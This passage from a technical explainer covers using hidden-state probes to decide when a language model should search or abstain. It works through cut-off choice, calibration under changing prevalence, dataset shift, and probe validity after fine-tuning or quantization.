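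Dey and colleagues haven't reported results for either probe. Their preliminary experiment used semantic entropy and another measure based on token probabilities to decide when Llama 2 7B should search while answering Natural Questions. Searching selectively with these two measures improved results by 5.9% and 4.7% over never searching, and by 3.3% and 2.1% over always searching. The experiment doesn't show that hidden states can be used to decide when to search.

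The proposed speed advantage is also untested. Training the probes would require counts of how often facts appear in the model's training text, which the developers of many models don't publish. Even with the text, the counts may not reflect whether the model can recall a fact.

### From a score to a decision

A deployed system needs a cut-off, although AUROC is computed without one. The best cut-off depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and 5 for a wrong answer. If the probability of a right answer is $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $5(1-p)$, so the model should answer only when $p$ is above 0.8.

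This rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions that the probe scores at 0.8. A probe can rank answers perfectly without being calibrated. In the Volvo example, the two right answers ranked first, but their scores were 0.465 and 0.080, so a system that accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected both.

Calibration also depends on how common unknown questions are. Suppose a probe flags 80% of unknown questions and 20% of known ones. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian with equal variance, its AUROC is about 0.88, regardless of how common unknown questions are. If half of 1,000 questions are unknown, the probe flags 400 unknown and 100 known questions, so 80% of the flagged questions are actually unknown. If only 100 are unknown, it flags 80 unknown and 180 known questions, and that share falls to 31%.

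A deployer can correct for this change if the hidden states within each class stay the same. Let $\pi$ be the share of unknown questions in the original data and $\pi'$ the share in use. The odds that a question is unknown then become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. Lowering the share of unknown questions from 50% to 10% divides these odds by 9, which gives a probability of 0.31.

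Hidden states can also differ between datasets, so a cut-off chosen on one dataset may raise many false alarms on another. A deployer therefore needs labelled questions from the intended use. With 200 known questions, a false-alarm rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, precise enough to detect a large change.

Fine-tuning can make these measurements out of date. It may shift the hidden states, so the old probe's scores no longer mean the same thing. It may also teach the model new facts or make it forget old ones, which changes the correct known/unknown labels. For example, the GeoDe probe describes the model before abstention training. Whether the probe would still work on the trained model's hidden states can't be determined from that model's replies.

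*Two Refusals or One?* tested quantization, a milder change than fine-tuning, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantization mostly preserved the directions for safety refusals and epistemic abstention. Fine-tuning may not preserve them, because it is meant to change behaviour. Before relying on the old probe, a deployer would need to ask the fine-tuned model a set of test questions, label them again from its answers, and check both the probe's AUROC and its calibration.
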